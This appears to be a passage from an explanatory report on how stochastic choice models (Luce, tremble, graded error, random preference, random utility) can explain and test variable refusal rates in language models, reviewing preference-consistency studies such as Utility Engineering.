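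Listing an option can also change the request. If the prompt lists complying and adding a disclaimer as an option, the model may infer that the developer expects caution, or that some help is acceptable. The tester would then measure the effect of that hint along with the effect of a larger menu. Adding an equally suggestive sentence to every menu would reduce the problem.

### Buchanan and Foster's study of twelve models

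Buchanan and Foster provide the broadest test of whether language models have consistent odds across menus. In June 2026, they studied seven open models and five commercial ones, all without a reasoning trace. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and risk, and the model had to choose one by writing a single letter. For the open models, they read the scores for each letter directly. For most tests of the commercial models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated samples at temperature 1.0.

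When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Their rankings were also mostly transitive, with few cycles. The models did much worse on two tests of features that ought not to matter. In the first, both letters stood for the same portfolio, so each should have had a probability of one half. In the second, a third portfolio appeared that was worse than both of the others on return and risk, and the odds between the first two should have stayed the same. All the scores below run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best:

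| Model | No cycles | Identical options treated alike | Independence of the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
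| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

An independence score of 0.92 corresponds to about a 17% change in the odds, and a score of 0.12 to a 15-fold change. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position explains the failures on both tests. But scores on the two tests correlate at only about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does very badly on the first test and well on the second, and Gemma 2 9B does the opposite.

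The size of a model's scores seems to explain more. If a model's scores are all ten times larger, any shift in its log odds is also ten times larger, even though its ranking is the same. Among the seven open models, those that respond more steeply to a difference in value almost always have lower independence scores (rank correlation −0.96), though the pattern is weaker with the commercial models included. Buchanan and Foster also trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk, with the scores scaled by 1, 2 and 4. Their independence scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, respectively. A low independence score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model's values are less stable.

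Position had more effect when the options were closer in value. Buchanan and Foster showed the open models each pair of portfolios twice, once in each order, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standards.

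Asking four of the models to reason first did not help. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average odds in favor of the first position rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1. The first position's advantage also grew for two other models, and for Qwen 3 8B the direction reversed. That reversal may mean little, because the direction also reversed without reasoning when Buchanan and Foster used a different set of portfolios.

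The most useful finding for refusals is that a model can rank options consistently while the odds between them depend on irrelevant details, especially when the options are close in value. Refusing and helping are likely to be close in value for borderline requests. If a model refuses the lock question 70% of the time and the tester rewords the menu, the model might still refuse more often than not, but at a rate of 55% or 90%.

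The scores themselves apply less well to refusals. Developers train models specifically on when to refuse, and probably not on which portfolio to prefer, so refusals could be steadier than portfolio choices or more sensitive to wording. Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to portfolios and to choices made in a single token. A real refusal is longer and often follows a reasoning trace. It also usually answers a prompt that lists no options, so the model can't favour the one listed first.

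### How training can produce graded choice

So far the weights have been a description of behaviour. Standard training methods give one reason to expect them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which scores responses according to what human raters preferred. They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage. The training objective is

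expected reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of a response y, π₀(y) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, which introduces a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier). At the optimum, a small change in the probability of any response brings no gain, so for every response

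reward(y) − β × (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and absorbing the constants gives

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

This is a Luce rule in which each response's weight combines how likely it was before training with how much reward it earns. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

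Now suppose that every refusal of a request earns one reward and every helpful answer another. Adding up the responses of each kind gives

log odds of refusing = log odds in the reference model + (reward for refusing − reward for helping) / β

Take a reference model that refuses a request 10% of the time, so its odds of refusing are 1 to 9. If the scaled reward gap, the last term in the equation, is 4.6, training multiplies the odds by exp(4.6), or about 99. The new odds are 11 to 1, which is a refusal probability of about 0.92. Other gaps give other rates:

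| Scaled reward gap | Refusal probability after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 4.6 | 0.92 |
| 6.9 | 0.99 |

In this example the model helps 8% of the time, although refusing earns more reward. A model that always refused would do worse on the objective because the extra penalty would outweigh the extra reward, so the 8% are not failures of execution. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, include this trade-off, along with random utility, among the standard explanations of why someone might choose differently in identical circumstances.

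Real training may not reach this optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that cannot represent the ideal policy exactly tends to concentrate on a few rewarded responses when β is small. Either effect would make refusals closer to all-or-nothing than the formula implies. The steady refusals Kanke recorded for GPT-5.5 could come from such a collapse or from large reward gaps.

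### Whether the odds measure strength of preference

In the training formula, a larger reward gap produces higher odds of refusing if everything else stays the same. The log odds of refusing might therefore seem to measure how strongly a model prefers to refuse. Buchanan and Foster make a similar interpretation when they treat gaps between scores as gaps in utility.

The odds also depend on how often the reference model refused before training. In the example, a reward gap of zero still leaves a 10% refusal rate, and if the reference model had already refused 92% of the time, the trained model would too. With an open model, a tester can separate the effect of the reward gap from that of the reference model by comparing the log odds before and after training, if the developer has released both versions. Developers of commercial models rarely give outsiders access to the earlier version.

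Even then, the result is the reward gap divided by β. A scaled gap of 4.6 could come from a small difference in reward with a weak penalty or a large difference with a strong one, so we can't compare two models' preferences by comparing their odds. Sampling at a temperature other than 1.0 also changes the scale.

The reward may also misrepresent what people wanted. Reward models usually assume the Luce rule, and Xu and colleagues show how near-copies of an answer can distort their scores. They trained a reward model on choices among four answers to a factual question, one written by GPT-3.5 and three by GPT-4. Even when a large majority of raters preferred GPT-4's answers, the model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, because the three similar answers had split the majority's votes. A set with one refusal and three versions of the same help could inflate the reward for refusing in the same way.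 Xu and colleagues consider the flaw minor in the usual method, which compares answers in pairs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a general requirement that adding copies of existing answers leave the learned reward unchanged.

Comparisons within one model are safer because the temperature and β stay the same. If a tester makes the lock question more dangerous and the log odds of refusing rise by 2, the rise could still come from the reference model, which may already have refused the more dangerous version more often.

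## Stable values with error, and values that vary

The Luce rule describes how often a model chooses each option but does not explain why the choice varies. In the mid-1990s, economists proposed three more specific models of choice to explain why people often choose differently when they face the same pair of gambles twice. These models formalize the tremble, graded error and random preference.

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people's choices between gambles are about 75–85% consistent on average. A model that refuses the lock question with probability 0.7 would give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

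### Two kinds of error

In the model that David Harless and Colin Camerer published in 1994, the chooser picks the worse of two options with a fixed probability, whatever the options are. This kind of error is called a tremble. Braga gives a possible cause in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*: the chooser sometimes misunderstands the task or stops paying attention, and then picks either option with equal chance. Half of these lapses still lead to the better option, so an error rate of 30% requires lapses in 60% of draws. If such lapses explain the varying answers to the lock question, the language model chooses without using its ranking more often than it follows it.

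In John Hey and Chris Orme's model, also from 1994, errors depend on how far apart the options are. Let V be the amount by which the chooser values refusing above helping. On each occasion the chooser perceives V plus an error, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and refuses if the total is above zero. Then

P(refuse) = Φ(V / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is graded error. A refusal probability of 0.7 means that V is about 0.52 times σ. If the request became more dangerous and V doubled, the model would refuse 85% of the time, and if V tripled, 94%.

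Sampling reveals only the ratio of V to σ, not the size of either. The same is true of the reward gap and β.

Thurstone's older model attaches the fluctuation to each option instead of to the comparison. The utility of refusing comes from one bell curve, with mean μ(R) and standard deviation σ(R), and the utility of helping comes from another. The chooser takes whichever is higher. If the two draws are independent, their variances add up:

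P(refuse) = Φ( (μ(R) − μ(H)) / √(σ(R)² + σ(H)²) )

With both standard deviations set to 1, a refusal probability of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.74 between the means.

Whether the noise belongs to the options or to the comparison makes no difference for a single pair, but it does with three options. Braga points out that the Harless–Camerer and Hey–Orme models apply only to pairs, and that a chain of pairwise choices needs extra assumptions. Suppose a model ranks refusing above partial help and partial help above full help, and errs in 30% of comparisons. If it compares refusing with partial help and then compares the winner with full help, it refuses 49% of the time. If it compares the two kinds of help first, it refuses 70% of the time. Thurstone's model avoids this dependence on order because every option has its own utility on each draw.

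### Random preference

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1995 that the chooser makes no errors. It has a collection of rankings, each with a fixed probability. For every decision it draws one and takes the option at the top, or picks evenly if several options tie. Therefore

P(refuse) = share of rankings with refusing above helping + half the share in which they tie

Refusing could rank first in fewer than 70% of draws and still fit the lock question. For example, it could rank first in 60%, with helping first in 20% and the two tied in the remaining 20%. The same approach works for larger menus, because a single ranking covers every option.

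Economists have fitted all three models to people's choices between gambles. In Braga's review of those studies, the constant tremble performs worst when used alone, and Harless and Camerer themselves rejected it. In a 2002 study by Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, random preference combined with a constant tremble fit best, so people may both change their rankings and make mistakes.

### Why noise and changing rankings look alike

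In a random utility model, the chooser takes the option with the highest utility, and the utilities vary from draw to draw. Im (2024), in *“Stochastic Choice Theory” by Tomasz Strzalecki Chapter 1 & 2*, explains that for a finite set of options, choice probabilities can come from random utilities if and only if they can come from a distribution over rankings.

The reason is that each draw of the noise leaves the options in some order. If we count how often each order comes up, we get a distribution over rankings, which someone else could draw from and follow without error. Take a model that refuses 70% of the time, helps fully 20% of the time and helps in part 10% of the time, and suppose that these rates come from fixed values plus the Gumbel noise that produces the Luce rule. To find the probability of each order, we choose the first option and then choose the second from the two that remain:

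| Order, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, full help, partial help | 0.7 × 2/3 | 46.7% |
| Refuse, partial help, full help | 0.7 × 1/3 | 23.3% |
| Full help, refuse, partial help | 0.2 × 7/8 | 17.5% |
| Partial help, refuse, full help | 0.1 × 7/9 | 7.8% |
| Full help, partial help, refuse | 0.2 × 1/8 | 2.5% |
| Partial help, full help, refuse | 0.1 × 2/9 | 2.2% |

On every menu, a chooser who draws one of these six rankings and follows it perfectly has the same choice probabilities as the chooser with fixed values and Gumbel errors. The same kind of equivalence holds for the tremble. If a chooser lapses in 60% of draws and then picks among the available options with equal probability, its choice probabilities match those of an error-free chooser that has the true ranking in 40% of draws and a ranking picked at random from all six in the other 60%.

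The accounts differ partly in how we interpret the noise. When a draw ranks full help highest, the answer is a mistake on the error account, but on the random preference account it is what the model preferred at that moment. Researchers often settle this by definition. Chen and Liu distinguish response error from utility that depends on the chooser's state, yet they list mood changes as a cause of response error. A mood could equally be a state in which the person values things differently.

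The accounts can also differ in whether they predict correlated choices. With stable utility plus error, the values stay the same and each choice has a new, independent error. Loomes and Sugden assumed a new ranking for every decision, so separate choices are independent in their model too. But a language model with a mixed disposition might stay in one state across several choices, such as all those that follow from the same reasoning trace. Those choices would be correlated, which independent errors can't explain.

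Finally, the models put different restrictions on the distribution over rankings. Suppose a model draws one of these three rankings with equal probability:

- refuse, partial help, full help
- partial help, full help, refuse
- full help, refuse, partial help

A model whose preferences vary randomly between draws can favour refusing over partial help in two-thirds of draws, partial help over full help in two-thirds, and full help over refusing in two-thirds. A model with fixed values and equal, independent noise cannot produce this cycle, because it always chooses the higher-valued option in a pair more than half the time. A tester who found such a cycle could therefore reject that kind of noise, but other kinds, such as noise correlated across options, might still explain it.

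### Different rankings behind the same choices

Suppose we accept that a model's ranking changes. We may still be unable to find out which rankings it draws from. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits this point to the mathematician Peter Fishburn, who showed in 1998 that different distributions over rankings can produce identical choice probabilities. Four options are enough for an example. Call them *a*, a plain refusal; *b*, a refusal that suggests a locksmith; *c*, help with a warning; and *d*, plain help. Two models draw their rankings as follows:

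| | Half of draws | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Model 2 | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

If both kinds of refusal are available, each model splits evenly between them. If only one kind is available, each model always picks it. If the menu contains only the two kinds of help, each model splits evenly between those. The models therefore have the same choice probabilities on every menu, so drawing more samples can't distinguish them.

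The two models still differ in a way that could matter to a developer. In Model 1, the state that favours the plain refusal also favours adding a warning, while in Model 2 it favours leaving the warning out. A single choice reveals only the top option, so it can't show which preferences go together. A tester would need to see the model choose between the two refusals and then between the two kinds of help before it draws a new ranking.

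Im notes that with three options or fewer, only one distribution over rankings fits the data if a tester can observe choices from every menu. For example, the probability of the order "refuse, full help, partial help" equals the chance of choosing full help over partial help, minus the chance of choosing full help when all three are available. For the model in the earlier table, that is 0.667 − 0.2 = 0.467. Larsen's three labels for responses therefore avoid Fishburn's problem, though more detailed labels may not. Economists can also restore uniqueness by limiting which rankings are possible or by collecting richer data, such as sequences of choices. But even though the six probabilities in the table are unique, they fit both fixed values with errors and changing values without errors.

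### *Utility Engineering*

*Utility Engineering*, published in February 2025 by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two universities, is the best-known application of these models to language models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models, 18 open and 5 commercial, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and required them to answer with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0.

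The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm chose which ones to ask about, favouring pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The Thurstone model fitted to the answers gives each outcome its own mean and standard deviation and treats all the utilities as independent.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. They sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences would form a cycle, such as preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. The researchers concluded that language models develop coherent value systems, which become stronger with scale.

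These results are good evidence that the largest models rank most of the outcomes consistently, at least when answering this kind of question. They are weaker evidence about the choices that vary. If a model prefers each higher-ranked option in a set of three with a probability of 0.7, and we sample each pair separately, the choices form a cycle 21% of the time, whether the 0.7 comes from errors or from changing values. A cycle rate below 1% therefore implies that such sets are rare, but it doesn't show what causes the variation in them. The accuracy score has a similar limitation because the researchers reduced each probability to a simple preference before scoring it, so a pair with a probability of 0.55 counted the same as one with 0.95.

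### The dispute over order effects

When two outcomes were close, some models picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Critics of the paper see this as a confound. They argue that if an option's position can decide the answer, the fitted utilities may partly measure the format of the question, and the underlying preferences may be weak or absent.

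Mazeika and colleagues respond that always picking the same letter is how models express indifference when they have to choose. They asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and a sum of money, presenting the options in both orders. With $3,000, it answered "A" both times. With $10,000 it picked the money both times, and with $1,000 it picked the car. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and across many models this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

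This evidence shows that a strong preference can outweigh a bias towards a letter, so position does not decide everything. But the model may still prefer one outcome when it chooses the same letter in both orders. Suppose GPT-4o has a fixed bias towards "A" that adds to any difference in value. If the bias is larger than the difference, the model answers "A" in both orders, and otherwise it picks the better outcome. This would produce the same three results. Averaging over the two orders would also improve the fit, because the bias favours each outcome in one order and disfavours it in the other. Buchanan and Foster found that position mattered most between investment portfolios of similar value, but indifference and a fixed bias both predict that.

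A smaller change in the sum could help to distinguish indifference from a slight preference hidden by order bias. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If order bias were hiding a slight preference for the car, the extra $100 might change nothing. In that case, averaging over the two orders would record a real preference as a tie. The three sums in the published example are too far apart to show which explanation is right.

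### What the fitted variance measures

Averaging over option orders also creates the same problem as pooling temperatures did in Larsen's data. A model that always answers "A" never varies under identical conditions, but it gets the same 50% score as a model that picks at random.

The fit cannot separate the effects of the prompt from sampling noise, mistakes or real changes in values. All of them can make a win rate less extreme, and the fitted means and standard deviations reflect their combined effect. A large standard deviation for an outcome could mean that the model's valuation of it changes, that the model often misjudges it, or that its answers depend on how the question presents it.

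Treating utilities as independent also hides a correlation that changing values would probably produce. If a model sometimes takes the lock question to come from a burglar and sometimes from a tenant, the utilities of partial and full help should rise and fall together. Suppose each utility has a standard deviation of 1, and the mean for full help is 0.5 higher. If the two are independent, the model prefers full help 64% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, this rises to 87%, because most of the variation cancels out in the comparison. A fit that assumes independence would need a larger gap between the means or smaller standard deviations to reproduce the 87%.

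Some later work simplifies the model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) collected 12,500 comparisons from a bank of 500 concepts and set the standard deviation to 1 for every item. This makes the utilities easier to estimate, but if one item's value fluctuates more than the others, the model can reflect that only in the item's mean.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used the same forced-choice method on ladders of seven graded outcomes. It compared each step with 30 other statements, ten times in each order, to see how the win rate changes along the ladder. A pure tremble would make the win rate jump from one fixed level to another at a single step, so a gradual rise would count against it. Graded error could produce a gradual rise, but so could random preference, if the model's rankings place the comparison statement at different points on the ladder.

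A model may also refuse to choose either option, which makes its preferences harder to measure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour, counted each answer that did not pick an option as half a vote for each. Chawla and colleagues discarded answers that they could not match to an option. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the time and otherwise always picks the same option. The half-vote method gives that option a win rate of 80%, and discarding refusals gives it 100%. A reader could not tell from either figure that the model often refuses. A fit can include a preference for refusing only if refusing is one of the options.

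### Evidence against a single ranking with equal noise

In Chawla and colleagues' study, seven open models worked on four tasks with 50 items each: judging jokes, deciding whom a runaway car should hit, and comparing the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model compared every pair of items repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

The researchers tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices by using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if a model chooses refusing over partial help 70% of the time and partial help over full help 60% of the time, it must choose refusing over full help at least 70% of the time. Any model with fixed values and equal, independent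 noise satisfies this condition, because the gap in value between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

The choices violated the condition more than sampling noise would explain, for every model and task, even when the researchers analysed each version of the prompt and each order separately. Position and wording therefore cannot explain all the violations. The violations varied widely in size. The average shortfall exceeded the expected one by about 9 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B's choices about whom to sacrifice, but by only 0.02 points in Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of city populations.

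This does not necessarily conflict with the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues tested different models, mostly smaller than the largest ones in that study. Choices can also violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle.

Failing the test also does not rule out every model with one fixed ranking. *Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others, which can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose three options have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The first beats the second 92% of the time and the second beats the third 63% of the time, but the first beats the third only 74% of the time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a broader class of models in which some pairs are easier to tell apart than others, and these models do not require strong stochastic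 transitivity either.

Some violations are harder to explain with unequal noise. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If these rates are accurate, the independent bell curves in *Utility Engineering* cannot produce them, because the option with the higher mean is always preferred more than half the time.

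Chawla and colleagues' alternative combines all three kinds of variation. The model draws one of up to five rankings. It then tosses a fair coin with some probability α, and otherwise chooses with a graded error around the values in that ranking. Even with only one ranking, a refusal probability of 0.7 has many possible explanations. For instance, the model could toss a coin in 20% of draws and refuse with a probability of 0.75 in the rest. Chawla and colleagues use "random utility models" only for models with fixed scores and independent, identical noise, but their mixture is also one in the broader sense used here.

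The number of rankings needed to fit the choices differed by model and task. For the choices about whom to sacrifice, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, though in simulations the method was less reliable at recovering five. Gemma 4 31B's answers required only one, and the model tended to spare children and pregnant women. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used one ranking or very nearly one. The choices in these cases still violated strong stochastic transitivity, so a violation does not by itself show that a model switches between rankings.

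In the comparisons of cities, the extra rankings reflected confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities by population in its main ranking, but third in two others that together accounted for 41% of the weight. Similarly, a model could refuse the lock question only some of the time because its estimate of how often burglars ask such things varies, while its concern about burglary stays the same.

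Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from one ranking with correlated noise. They suggest checking the inferred rankings against the models' reasoning traces or internal activations.

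## Tests that change the request or the options

Collecting more samples of one prompt can't show whether a model's refusals vary because it makes errors or because its ranking of the options changes. A tester has to change the request or the options and measure how the refusal rate changes. Researchers who study human choice use four tests of this kind: they offer an option that is plainly worse than another, raise the stakes in steps, add an option, or compare options in pairs to look for cyclic preferences. Experimenters have run versions of all four on language models, but rarely on refusals.

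### Offering a plainly worse option

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. To test this with refusals, a tester could tell a model that two users have asked how to open a common door lock without its key, and that it can answer only one of them. One user is locked out of their own flat, and the other plans to burgle a neighbour's. The same answer serves both, so helping the locked-out user dominates because it does less harm and at least as much good. If the model refuses both, the tester counts that separately.

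Suppose the model's ranking changes between draws but always puts the tenant above the burglar. Random preference then predicts that the model never helps the burglar. A tremble predicts a fixed rate of mistakes, however bad the worse purpose is. Graded error predicts fewer mistakes as the gap widens, for example if the worse purpose changes from a prank on a flatmate to burglary to an attack on the person inside. The table shows how often the model would help the wrong person if both kinds of error produced 30% mistakes at the smallest gap:

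| Account | Small gap in value | Twice the gap | Three times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Graded error | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| Random preference, all rankings agree | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A falling rate would count against the tremble, and a flat rate above zero would count against graded error. If the model repeatedly helped the burglar, that would count against random preference, unless the model sometimes enters a state in which it ranks helping the burglar first.

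If the model makes no mistakes on an extreme pair, we learn little, because graded error would also produce almost none there. We would learn more if it made no mistakes on pairs with a tiny gap but still varied on requests where harm and usefulness conflict. If 300 samples contain no dominated choices, the true rate is probably below about 1%.

He and Natenzon describe a human experiment with this structure, which Soltani, De Martino and Camerer published in 2012. The experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. When they introduced a lottery that dominated the low-risk one, students chose the new lottery 95% of the time over the low-risk lottery but only 78% of the time over the high-risk one. Students chose another lottery, which the low-risk one dominated, 4% of the time over the low-risk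 lottery and 33% of the time over the high-risk one.

Errors that depend only on the gap in value can't explain these results, because the two original lotteries were about equally attractive. Changes in attitudes to risk can explain most of the results. A student who feels cautious and one who feels bold should both take the dominating lottery over the one it dominates, but they may disagree about the high-risk lottery. The remaining 4% to 5% of dominated choices look like lapses.

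He and Natenzon offer another explanation, in which values stay fixed but errors are rarer when two options are easy to compare. In their model,

P(i over j) = F( (u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j) )

where u is the value of an option, d measures how different the two options are, and F is a rising function. Two requests that differ only in the user's stated purpose have a small d, so the model would rarely confuse them. A low rate of dominated choices would therefore be compatible with fixed values as well as with random preference.

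Buchanan and Foster used a version of this design with investment portfolios, and every model favoured the dominating portfolio. No published study appears to have tried the design with requests that a model might refuse.

### Raising the harm in steps

A tester can also write a ladder of requests, such as six versions of the lock question that range from a locked-out tenant to someone who plans to attack the occupant. The refusal probabilities at the six steps form a response curve. Each account predicts a different shape:

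| Account | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded error | 1% | 7% | 31% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| 10% tremble | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Two dispositions | 0% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

For graded error, the value of refusing rises evenly and overtakes the value of helping halfway between steps 3 and 4. The error has a standard deviation of one step, so the refusal rate follows a smooth S-curve. With the tremble, the refusal rate jumps suddenly from a floor to a ceiling. In the last row, the model is strict in 70% of draws and refuses from step 3 upwards. In the other 30% it is lenient and refuses only at step 6, so the refusal rate plateaus between those steps.

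Unfortunately, a smooth S does not rule out changing values. Suppose a model makes no errors but draws a new threshold T for each response, and refuses if the harm x is above the threshold. If T follows a bell curve with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then

P(refuse at x) = P(T < x) = Φ(x − 3.5)

This is exactly the graded-error curve in the table. Any curve that never falls as harm rises could come from some spread of thresholds, so a rising curve isn't evidence against random preference. Even the tremble's curve could arise this way, if the model refuses every step in 10% of draws, refuses none in another 10%, and has a threshold between steps 3 and 4 in the rest.

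A plateau is more informative, but it could also mean that the model rates steps 3 and 5 as equally harmful. To check, the tester can ask the model to help only one of the two people at those steps. If it almost always helps the less dangerous person, yet refuses each request 70% of the time when it appears alone, then graded error with a constant spread can't explain the results. Under that account, equal refusal rates imply equal values, so the model would choose each person about half the time. A model with two dispositions could produce both results.

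Testers should plot each ladder separately. If a model switches abruptly from helping to refusing on every ladder, but at different steps, the average over many ladders will still be a smooth S-shaped curve.

Few researchers have published response curves for refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports one for the open model OLMo-3, on requests whose harm lay in the user's intent. The model refused none of the harmless requests, and it refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of the harmful ones at four rising levels of severity. These rates fit neither an S-shaped curve nor a plateau. The paper's explanation is that the model's refusals depend on harmful content on the surface of a request and only weakly on intent. This is close to the habit-of-wording account, which predicts that the refusal rate stays the same when requests become more dangerous but their wording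 stays similar. But the model refused so few requests that most of the curve may lie at severities higher than those tested.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) plots refusals against how strongly researchers steered a model towards refusing by altering its internal activity. Refusals rose with steering strength and then levelled off. However, refusals of harmless prompts rose too, so steering strength can't stand in for harm. The curves also average over many prompts, so a smooth rise could come from prompts that each switch abruptly at a different strength.

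### Adding an option

Suppose a model refuses the lock question half the time when its only alternative is to help fully. A tester then adds partial help as a third option. Under the Luce rule, the probabilities of refusing and of helping fully must fall by the same proportion. Random utility models require only that neither probability rises, a weaker condition called regularity.

Regularity holds because if refusing ranks above both kinds of help in a draw, it also ranks above full help alone. Adding an option therefore can't increase the number of draws in which refusing comes first. This is true whether the rankings vary because the model's values change or because noise disturbs fixed values. It is also true for a tremble that picks among the available options with equal probability.

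Block and Marschak derived a fuller set of conditions. For three options x, y and z, they require each of the following quantities to be zero or more, and the same must hold with the letters in any other order:

| Quantity | What it equals in a random utility model |
|---|---|
| P(x from xyz) | The chance that x ranks first |
| P(x from xy) − P(x from xyz) | The chance of the order z, x, y |
| 1 − P(x from xy) − P(x from xz) + P(x from xyz) | The chance that x ranks last |

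The middle row is regularity. To see how the test works, take a model that prefers refusing to partial help 60% of the time, refusing to full help 70% of the time, and partial to full help 80% of the time. With all three available, it refuses in 50% of samples, helps in part in 40% and helps fully in 10%. The formula in the middle row then gives the probability of every order:

| Order, best first | Calculation | Probability |
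|---|---|---|
| Refuse, partial help, full help | 0.8 − 0.4 | 40% |
| Refuse, full help, partial help | 0.2 − 0.1 | 10% |
| Partial help, refuse, full help | 0.7 − 0.5 | 20% |
| Partial help, full help, refuse | 0.3 − 0.1 | 20% |
| Full help, refuse, partial help | 0.6 − 0.5 | 10% |
| Full help, partial help, refuse | 0.4 − 0.4 | 0% |

The six results add up to 100%, and the two orders that start with refusing add up to 50%, the refusal rate in the full menu. The sums work out this way for any choice probabilities, so if none of the six results is negative, they form a distribution over rankings that reproduces all the data. If the model refused 65% of the time with all three options available, the order "full help, refuse, partial help" would need a probability of 0.6 − 0.65, or −5%, so no random utility model could explain the data.

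With three options, regularity is therefore enough to guarantee that some random utility model fits. With four or more it is only the first layer of the conditions, as *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) points out. For a fourth option w, one of the extra conditions is

P(x from xy) − P(x from xyz) − P(x from xyw) + P(x from xyzw) ≥ 0

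This is the chance that x beats y but loses to both z and w. If the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.05, x is never chosen more often from a larger menu, yet the total is −0.05. Block and Marschak proved that every random utility model satisfies the full set of conditions. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978: any choice probabilities that satisfy the conditions can be explained by a random utility model. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) describes the key step, which is to construct a probability distribution over rankings from the choice data.

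People sometimes violate regularity. In the attraction effect, adding an option that x dominates makes people choose x more often. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) lists a second violation, the repulsion effect, in which adding the dominated option makes people choose x's rival more often.

To look for an attraction effect, a tester could first let a model choose between full help and a refusal that suggests calling a locksmith, then add a curt refusal with no suggestion as a third option. If the model then chose the locksmith refusal 60% of the time instead of 50%, neither independent errors nor a fixed distribution of rankings could explain the change. The tester would need about 390 samples with each set of options for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

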